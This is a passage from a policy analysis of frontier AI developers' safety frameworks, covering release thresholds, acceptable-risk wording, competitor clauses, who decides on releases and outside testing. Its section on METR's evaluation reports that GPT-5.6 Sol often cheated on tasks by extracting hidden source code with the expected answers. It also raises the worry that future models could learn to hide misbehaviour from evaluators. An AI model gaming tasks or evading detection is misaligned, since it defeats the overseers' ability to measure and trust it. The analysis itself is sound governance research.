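At each threshold, Anthropic recommends a "strong argument" that must cover particular people and routes to harm. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic will try to advance these recommendations but doesn't commit to following them unilaterally. By contrast, Anthropic's 2025 promise to keep risks acceptably low applied whatever its competitors did.

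| Threshold | Argument recommended for the industry | Anthropic's own plan | Does Anthropic expect to meet the recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Yes, but without a guarantee |
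| Novel chemical or biological weapons | The same for all threat actors, including well-funded teams | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection and response | It makes no prediction |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | Yes, but without a guarantee |
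| Automated research | State-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves are unlikely to cause catastrophe | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, test alignment and get outside review | It expects to lead the industry, but without a guarantee |

The gap is clearest for novel weapons. Anthropic thinks making the recommended argument would probably require security close to Security Level 4 on the research organization RAND's scale. In its own plan, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security has to withstand.

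For known weapons, Anthropic makes an unusually concrete promise to keep its filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which it introduced to block dangerous requests and answers. A tester could check this by running the same attacks against the old and new filters. The weakness is that the required robustness stays the same while the models become more dangerous.

### "Sufficiently minimize" and "acceptable level"

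OpenAI can stop adding safeguards once those in place "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Google can stop once the risk is at an "acceptable level". Neither company defines these terms with a probability of harm, a level of confidence or a required test. OpenAI lists safeguards and tests only as examples, and Google leaves the choice open.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't specify what chance of severe harm would be too high. One member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could think a release has a 1 in 100 chance of causing severe harm each year, another could think the chance is 1 in 100,000, and both could sincerely conclude that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar criticism. It also objects that OpenAI never states how sure it has to be, and that "sufficiently minimize" would fit any level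 of dangerous capability equally well.

The Frontier Governance Framework doesn't supply a number either, but it requires OpenAI to record why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that reasoning. For Heron, the record might list a widely shared jailbreak or a decision to allow fine-tuning as grounds for a new assessment. This makes it easier to tell when a decision is out of date, even if nobody can tell exactly how much risk the company accepted.

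Other industries define acceptable risk more precisely. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than each manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. They also find that AI developers often leave out safety margins to account for weak tests, later improvements in a model and safeguards that fail.

Another gap they identify is that developers tend to judge each risk separately. If a company accepted five independent risks with a 1% chance each, the chance of at least one occurring would be 4.9%, which the company might find unacceptable even though it accepted each risk individually. Anthropic partly addresses this by including an overall risk assessment in its Risk Reports.

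The companies have reasons for keeping their standards flexible. OpenAI says many safeguard techniques need more research. Google can't always predict which safeguards a future model will need, and wants them to be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". Anthropic used to specify lists of controls for future levels of capability but found this "overly rigid". A fixed list could oblige a company to maintain an outdated filter when it could spend the money on a better one. Numerical standards have problems too, because there is no history of AI-enabled catastrophes to show how often they happen, and a precise figure could make a guess seem more reliable than it is.

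These are good reasons not to commit to specific safeguards in advance, but they don't prevent a company from stating how much risk it would tolerate. It could replace its filters every month and keep the same risk limit. Its risk estimates would be rough, but it could publish them as ranges. If the limit were a 1 in 10,000 chance per year and the estimates ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, readers would at least know that the company was unsure whether it had met its limit.

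### When competitors' conduct counts

All three companies also let their competitors' actions affect how much risk they accept. The usual reason is that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what other models already make possible. If anyone can download a model that gives full instructions for an attack, blocking the same instructions in a new model prevents little harm.

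Section 4.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies when another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower its own requirements on three conditions:

- The change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

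But the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI doesn't apply the three conditions to that judgment. The group might therefore accept more residual risk because of a competitor's model without OpenAI announcing a change in its requirements.

Google has no separate procedure for taking other models into account. For misuse, it may consider their abilities and safeguards among other factors, and it doesn't have to announce that it has done so. Google leaves this factor out of its list for automated research and misalignment, presumably because a competitor's uncontrollable model would not make Google's own easier to control. However, it can accept weaker security than it recommends if similar models are protected at the same level.

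Anthropic sets more requirements for arguing from marginal risk, meaning that a model adds little to the risk from others. If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies partly on this argument to proceed, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' in its Risk Report. It must also explain how the comparison affected the decision, describe any benefits of continuing, and list what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small.

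Appendix A of Anthropic's policy works in the opposite direction, because competitors' conduct can oblige the company to be more careful:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and will delay development and deployment as needed while the lead lasts.
- If all relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, again delaying if necessary.
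- If one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The promises to delay apply only to models that have crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, or soon will. They also don't apply in a close race where at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but doesn't promise to.

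Anthropic justifies this approach by arguing that a careful developer that stopped alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI also reports the justification that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since a declaration could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports OpenAI's clause partly because the clause could make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, but expresses doubt that OpenAI would stay more protective than its competitors.

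The main criticism of such clauses is that they lower standards. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* described OpenAI's clause as reflecting growing competitive pressure. Suppose company A stops 99% of attacks, company B 90% and company C 80%. Under a rule like OpenAI's third condition, A could drop to 91% and still be more protective than B. If B then dropped to 81% to stay just above C, A could drop to 82%. OpenAI's first condition is supposed to prevent this, but it forbids only a "meaningful" increase in risk, and each step may look small compared with the existing risk.

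Marginal reasoning can also leave nobody responsible. If four companies offer equally dangerous models, each can correctly argue that withdrawing its own would change little, even though withdrawing all four would remove the danger. The third-party oversight that Anthropic favors would avoid this problem, because no company would have to act alone.

Until such oversight exists, one company's strict safeguards may achieve little unless they influence others, because attackers can use another model. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum defending Anthropic's rewrite, argues that widely used safeguards can influence policy even when companies haven't made ironclad commitments to them. Its author had hoped that governments would treat companies' voluntary practices as a minimum for regulation. If widely used safeguards do influence policy, a company that weakens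 its own because a competitor has none also weakens the example that regulators might follow, and an estimate of the release's marginal risk should include that effect.

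## Who decides on a release and how far test results bind them

OpenAI's chief executive has the final say on whether to release a model once the company has tested it and its safeguards. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the final say with one other employee. Google publishes less about who decides. Test results inform these decisions but rarely settle them, because nearly every release rule depends on a judgment that the decision-makers can make themselves.

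### OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards, but "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the CEO or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision. Leadership also decides which residual risks to accept. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

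The advisory group depends on the leadership it advises, which appoints its members for one-year terms, can reappoint them, and chooses the chair. The chair makes any final decision for the group. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation. OpenAI explains that the group cannot "filibuster", or hold up a decision by not finishing its review. OpenAI doesn't limit this clause to decisions that make a model safer or to emergencies, where it would make sense because leaders might need to withdraw a model within hours. OpenAI also has a separate fast track for urgent risks.

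These powers create some doubt about OpenAI's central promise. The company promises not to deploy a model with High capability until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and it makes the advisory group responsible for assessing whether they do. Suppose the group finds the filter on Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier chapters, too weak, and the CEO releases Heron anyway. Arguably the CEO has broken the framework, because the group responsible for the assessment found that the condition for release had not been met. But the CEO could reply that leadership makes "all final decisions", including which risks to accept. The text supports both readings, so an outside critic would struggle to prove a violation.

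OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a firmer rule. If a model's residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy it unless further measures sufficiently reduce the risk. However, the people who decide on deployment also judge what level of risk is acceptable. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes, but OpenAI doesn't mention that the board can stop a release.

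The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety across OpenAI, including its for-profit company. Accounts of its power differ. The Preparedness Framework says only the full board can reverse decisions, but UNB, a news agency, reported that the four-member committee can itself halt the release of a model it considers unsafe. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. In September 2026 the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who had evaluated frontier models for the US government, would join it.

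The committee's power to halt or reverse a release is most useful before the release, but the Preparedness Framework doesn't require leadership to notify the committee beforehand, even when leadership has rejected the advisory group's recommendation.

The advisory group also needs staff to prepare its evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. The framework makes leadership responsible for providing resources but sets no minimum, so OpenAI could cut the team heavily without violating the framework.

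OpenAI's leaders sometimes decide against a release. In September 2026, the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves the decision to an "appropriate governance function" without identifying it. The most likely candidate is Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which approves model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026). Google doesn't say in the report who sits on the forum, how its members settle disagreements or who can overrule them.

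Separate reviews of products built on the models partly make up for the lack of a clear rule on retesting an old model that gains new tools. When Google let Gemini carry out tasks in Chrome, for example, it added a second AI model that blocks actions the user didn't intend, and it required human confirmation for payments. But these measures mainly protect the user from scams and mistakes. Product reviewers could approve them without checking whether the new tools had brought the model closer to a Critical Capability Level.

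Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of the board of Alphabet, its parent company. The council advises on the long-term risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence, and Google does not describe it as approving individual releases. Alphabet's board could presumably intervene in a release, but Google has published no procedure for that.

### Anthropic

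Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the decision-makers are the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy and interprets it in unclear cases. Staff experts draft each Risk Report and ask colleagues to look for weaknesses in it. The CEO and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. The officer also approves individual deployment decisions, which matters because a new model may come out months before the next Risk Report.

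No test result blocks a release under this policy. If a model crosses a capability threshold, Anthropic only has to discuss this in the Risk Report. The policy doesn't specify what happens if the CEO and the officer disagree, or who can appoint or dismiss the officer. If the CEO can do both, the officer's approval may not be much of a check on the CEO's.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust usually hear about a decision after it has been made. The Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect part of its board. Both bodies receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism "promptly" after approval. In April 2026 Anthropic guaranteed the Trust regular briefings and let it request outside reviews, but neither change allows it to stop a release.

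As an exception, the board and the Trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on the risk other companies' models already pose. This safeguard is sensible, but executives who wanted to avoid the board would have a reason to conclude that the overall risk is low. They could then approve the report themselves, whereas they may need permission if they admit that the risk is high and point to competitors.

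Anthropic relies on its employees as a further check. At least 200 of them receive the complete Risk Report. Until July 2026, everyone with regular security clearance received it, but most of them now get a version with minimal redactions. Staff can report possible violations of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. About once a year, an outside party also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

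### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Meta's framework of February 2025 has the most distinctive rule of the other four companies. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as an automated attack that takes over a well-defended corporate network, and works back to the scenarios that could produce them. Its risk levels then depend on how far a model would help someone carry out such a scenario:

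- If the model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk, Meta stops development.
- If the model would give significant help without fully enabling a scenario, Meta does not release it until safeguards have lowered the risk to a moderate level.
- If the model would give no significant help, Meta can release it with suitable safeguards.

A leadership team approves the release, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards.

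Because of the word "uniquely", a model that enabled an attack would not reach Meta's top risk level if attackers could already carry out the same attack with other tools. Meta's threshold therefore depends partly on what competitors have released, whereas OpenAI's capability thresholds do not. Meta's approach keeps attention on actual harm, but the same model could drop to a lower risk level because another company had released something equally dangerous.

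Microsoft's 2025 framework gives the final decision to the executives in charge of its AI governance program, or to their delegates. Staff have to argue that safeguards have lowered the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. If Microsoft finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce, it commits to pausing development and deployment until it can. Anthropic dropped a similar commitment in 2026.

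Under its 2025 framework, Amazon will not deploy a model that has crossed a critical capability threshold unless the model has appropriate safeguards. Senior leaders review and approve the safeguards before deployment. As at OpenAI and Google, the company's own leaders decide what is appropriate.

xAI replaced its February 2025 draft in August of that year with a version that contains numerical release criteria. On requests that xAI restricts because they could contribute to severe harm, the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20. On a test of honesty, it must lie less than half the time. Outsiders could check criteria like these, which is a real advantage, but the numbers are lenient. If 5% of possible wordings got past the refusals, someone who tried 20 wordings at random would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The result also depends heavily on which requests xAI includes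 in the test.

### The decision rules compared

The table restates the main rules as if-then statements. A commitment is something the company promises to do. An expectation is something it predicts or hopes it will do but is free not to do. A judgment has no fixed test, so the result depends on who makes it. The rules for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI come from their 2025 documents.

| Company | If | Then | Status |
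|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model reaches High | OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Commitment, but whether they do is a judgment |
| OpenAI | A model reaches Critical | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Commitment, but what counts as adequate is a judgment |
| OpenAI | A model is about to reach Critical | OpenAI updates its framework first | Expectation, which OpenAI did not meet with GPT-6 Astra |
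| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a Critical Capability Level | Google does not deploy it externally until it finds the residual risk acceptable | Commitment, but what is acceptable is a judgment |
| Anthropic | A model can significantly help make known biological or chemical weapons | Anthropic keeps protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Commitment |
| Anthropic | The same | Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely | Expectation |
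| Anthropic | A Risk Report identifies serious risks | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead | Judgment |
| Anthropic | The decision relies heavily on competitors' risks | The board and the Trust must approve the report | Commitment, but what counts as heavy reliance is a judgment |
| Meta | A model would significantly help with a catastrophic scenario | Meta does not release it until safeguards lower the risk | Commitment, but what counts as significant is a judgment |
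| Microsoft | Microsoft can't sufficiently reduce a risk | It pauses development and deployment | Commitment, but what is sufficient is a judgment |
| Amazon | A model crosses a critical threshold | Amazon does not deploy it without appropriate safeguards | Commitment, but what is appropriate is a judgment |
| xAI | A model answers 1 in 20 restricted requests or more | It fails xAI's criterion for deployment | Commitment with a numerical test |

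Most of the commitments strictly specify what must follow from a judgment but leave the judgment itself open. A company that wanted to release a model could therefore usually do so without breaking its rule, by concluding that the safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic's promise on known weapons is harder to get around because it refers to protections that already exist.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

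Anthropic used to have a stricter rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained a 2023 promise to keep risks acceptably low. Each capability threshold required safeguards, grouped into AI Safety Levels. If a model was about to reach a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, removed that promise. Many of the required safeguards for more capable models became recommendations for the whole industry. In place of a pause, Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, in which it has to explain why it is going ahead. It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic publicly grades its own progress on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

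Suppose a model crosses the threshold for novel biological weapons before Anthropic has the stronger security that such a model would probably need. Under the old approach, Anthropic would have had to pause unless a competitor's conduct released it from that obligation. The new policy lets it follow its own more modest plan and explain in a Risk Report why it decided to continue.

By April 2, 2026, Anthropic had met two of the roadmap's goals by launching a set of "moonshot" security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves. This suggests that the roadmap gets work started, but launching projects and writing a report don't in themselves make a model safer. A goal that would delay a profitable release will be a harder test of whether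 Anthropic follows the roadmap.

The rewrite also removed the old threshold for automated AI research, along with the requirement to write a case on misalignment risks. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had struggled to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold. The new threshold is much higher, and an equivalent case is recommended but not required when a model crosses it.

#### The argument for the change

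Anthropic mainly argues that if a careful company stops alone, careless ones will take the lead, which is the collective-action problem described in the previous chapter. It concedes in version 3.4 that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore gave up the promise before ever having to stop because of it.

The argument is strongest against a long pause. If Anthropic stopped for a year while its competitors continued, it could well lose its influence on how the industry handles safety. It would lose much less by delaying a release for three weeks to repair a filter, yet the rewrite also removed the general duty to make that kind of delay. The argument also assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. That may be true, but Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to believe it.

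According to GovAI's summary, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argues that a company that promised to wait for the highest security levels on RAND's scale might wait indefinitely, because they aren't currently possible. He says even the ASL-3 protections took great effort to develop.

#### The charge of a broken promise

Critics say that Anthropic made its commitment look more binding than it was and then abandoned it. Some also argue that the original commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. If the company could withdraw its best-known promise as it became harder to keep, people have less reason to trust the new ones.

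The main reply is that the promise always had an exception. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The second version made the exception much broader, so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said that if it did this, it would also press the US government to act.

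This reply is only partly convincing. The exception was in a footnote, and as GovAI points out, Anthropic didn't correct people who thought the promise was binding. The exception also depended on what a competitor did, so it did not allow Anthropic to continue merely because the required safeguards were expensive or late.

The rewrite also changed Anthropic's default safeguards. Previously, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and raises them if it has a clear lead or competitors do better. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and in those cases the weaker safeguards now stay in place instead of the stronger ones.

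#### GovAI's assessment

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the GovAI analysis in a personal capacity, were critical at first but became more positive as they studied the policy. They thought Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and add other measures. They prefer the third choice and particularly value the Risk Reports, because these cover unreleased models and explain the company's reasons for going ahead.

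They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted public criticism and perhaps the attention of regulators, whereas a report that admits to high risk and defends the release probably won't. They give this worry limited weight because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the reports, and they note that Anthropic still mostly sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

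Honesty is a good reason for a company to drop a promise it doesn't intend to keep, but Anthropic could also have made a narrower promise in good faith. For example, a promise to suspend a model whenever its ASL-3 protections stopped working would have added little burden, because those protections already existed. Williams and Freund say it isn't clear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining unconditional commitments. They suggest minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals and board approval for models above a certain capability. They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

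In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. The clarification ruled out a possible misreading but added no obligations.

### Disagreement, deadlines and overruled advice

The frameworks say little about what happens when the people involved disagree. Suppose OpenAI's advisory group has nine members and six of them think Heron's safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI has no voting rule, so the chair can side with the other three and recommend release. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, but not dissenting views, so the CEO might read a recommendation to release without learning that two-thirds of the group opposed it.

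Anthropic comes closer to recording dissent, because internal criticism of a Risk Report goes to the CEO and later to the board and the Trust. But Anthropic doesn't require the CEO to answer the criticism, and the board usually sees it after the decision.

Neither company sets a minimum time for considering the evidence. OpenAI's advisory group could receive a Safeguards Report on Monday and have to make a recommendation on Tuesday. If the group asked for another week of testing, leadership could decide without it. A fixed review period would have drawbacks, especially when a company needs to release an urgent security fix, but it could be limited to new models at the High level or above.

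OpenAI employees can raise concerns under a separate company policy and request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information. An employee could learn this way that leadership had rejected the group's advice. Whether they would then speak up depends on the consequences they expect.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI until the company fired them. They addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the bodies that oversee safety there, including the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee. They fear that communications about their dismissal have made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly or to work with outside experts, and they call for clear internal procedures. The letter gives only their side of a disputed event, but an advisory group that learns about problems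 from staff will make worse recommendations if those staff keep quiet.

The largest gap concerns leaders who reject safety advice. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the advisory group without answering it in writing or informing the board. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major deployments, but it could leave out that the group had recommended against release. A company could require leaders who reject a safety recommendation to send the board a written explanation a few days before the release. The CEO would still decide, but the board would know about the disagreement in time to prevent the release.

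## Outside testers and what is published

People outside a company can also challenge a bad release decision if they can test the model or read the evidence in time. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all work with outsiders, but none of their frameworks guarantees that an outsider will test a given model before release.

### Three different jobs

"Third-party evaluation" can refer to three kinds of work. Some outsiders test the model, measuring its abilities or looking for bad behavior. Others test the safeguards by trying to get past the refusals, filters and monitors. A third group reviews the company's reasoning, often without running the model, to see whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

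For Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier chapters, an outside biologist might find that it helps beginners grow a pathogen. A hired attacker might find that its filter fails, and a reviewer might find that the company underestimated how many groups would try. None of them could have reached the others' conclusions from their own work, so news that outsiders "evaluated" a model can mislead. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, for example, it did not assess the model's alignment or its potential for misuse. OpenAI had given the model's reasoning version a precautionary High rating for one kind of misuse, biological and chemical weapons.

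The three companies promise different things for each job.

| Job | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | Works with third parties "when available and feasible", if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing | May engage outsiders "where appropriate" | Reports outsiders' tests "as appropriate" |
| Testing the safeguards | Works with third parties if it decides that a release warrants this and "high quality third-party testing is available" | The same general clause | Offers bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws |
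| Reviewing the reasoning | The Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to get independent expert opinions | The same general clause | External review of Risk Reports, mandatory in some cases |

OpenAI is obliged to give outside testers access only if it judges that a release needs deeper testing and that outside testing is feasible. It may seek outside tests of safeguards, particularly for models above the High threshold, but doesn't have to. In its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says only that it "may solicit" outside input.

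Google's clause is weaker still. It concerns outsiders who "inform" the company's practices but doesn't mention giving them a model. Google also consults external experts "as needed" when a model reaches an alert threshold.

### Anthropic's external review

Anthropic makes the most detailed promise of the three, in section 3.6 of its policy, although it calls the practice an experiment. An external reviewer receives the full Risk Report, except for what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer then comments publicly on whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where the reviewer disagrees and how Anthropic could reduce the risk.

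The reviewer also assesses the redactions in the public version and must say whether any redacted passage matters to a disagreement. Readers would then at least know when a dispute depended on something they could not see.

Anthropic picks the reviewers, but it must consult its board and get the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Reviewers need reasons to be candid and experience with tests for dangerous capabilities. The reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review can't have close personal ties to anyone there. Anthropic can divide a report among several reviewers as long as each section goes to at least one of them. That lets specialists review what they know, but it could mean that nobody outside Anthropic assesses the argument as a whole.

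The review is mandatory only if the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version also leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The CEO, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each decide that the second condition holds.

Suppose a model can replace the scarce experts needed for a novel biological weapon but can't replace Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic's policy would not automatically require an outside review, even if the company published a report on the model that was too heavily redacted to check.

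The Trust can close that gap by requesting an external review of a Risk Report or of particular sections. Version 3.2 of the policy, which took effect on April 29, 2026, gave it this power and the power to approve the reviewers. Anthropic must carry out any review the Trust requests, but the review can be private, so the public might never learn its findings. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report, and he thought it should do so next time. METR reviewed that report's section on automated research anyway.

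Timing limits what any of these reviews can achieve. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved a report before Anthropic gives it to the board and the Trust. Anthropic sends it to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. That may be optimistic, since METR's review of the August section came out 83 days after the report. Anthropic usually asks some trusted outsiders for feedback on a draft, and the two executives see whatever has arrived before they decide. It also hopes to have full reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may eventually require this.

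### How much time testers get

The table shows some of the testing periods that miclchen collected from system cards and evaluators' reports for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. They may not be typical, because companies often don't disclose how long outsiders had to test a model. AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, and CAISI is its American counterpart.

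| Model | Release | Tester | Access before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days with an earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | METR | First checkpoint 4 weeks before release; 3 weeks of testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | AISI | An early snapshot, 7 days before release |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | CAISI | One week |
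| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days with two pre-release checkpoints |

Several of these testers worked on versions that differed from the one the public received. This matters more for tests of safeguards than for tests of general ability, because a company may still be adjusting its safeguards in the last days before a launch.

#### Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on January 24 and another on January 26. It declined to give a formal assessment because it concluded that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card and released the model on February 5 without Apollo's assessment. An outside tester's inability to reach a conclusion therefore need not delay a release.

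Outside review of Anthropic's reasoning came later still. Anthropic published its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 five days after releasing the model. METR, which saw the report without redactions, published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on March 12. The review covers a revised version of the report dated March 3, and METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. The review could still improve the report, but by then customers had been using the model for 35 days.

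Anthropic has given METR substantial private evidence for such reviews. When METR reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, it saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). These exchanges can also change the report under review. During an earlier one, both the report and METR's review went through several revisions, and METR (2025) found Anthropic's redactions "justified on balance".

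#### GPT-5.5

AISI's work on GPT-5.5 led to a change before launch. The institute found a problem with the model's safeguards, which OpenAI said it had fixed. OpenAI also said its own campaigns with external attackers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI was unable to test the final configuration, and concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

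Outsiders took part in OpenAI's testing campaigns, but OpenAI ran them and reported the results itself. A fix can block the exact attack a tester reported but miss a close variant, and the people who found the original attack are well placed to look for such variants.

#### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) had unusually good access for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on June 26, 2026. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, the model's raw reasoning, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), and information about incidents inside the company. METR did not report how many days it had for the evaluation or any changes OpenAI made because of its findings.

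METR tried to measure the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, the time horizon was about 11 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the time horizon was over 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

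METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is plausible but not fully independent, because some of the evidence came from OpenAI itself.

METR also explained why tests like this may become less informative. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's open misbehavior, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If a future model behaved much better, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. An outsider with access only to the finished model can't tell whether it behaves well or hides its misbehavior, and would need to examine OpenAI's internal systems to find out.

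### Access depends on goodwill

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, even though its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. In September 2026, AISI lost access to some new models. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, although AISI's earlier findings had led Anthropic to change its safeguards. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that AISI would not get the two companies' next models either.

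The companies were acting partly at the request of the White House, which wanted American officials to review the models before the British did, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). By October 11 the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to a Telegraph story covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The companies could then share models with AISI again, but they still didn't have to. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on October 12, says that the institute does not seek to mandate requirements for developers.

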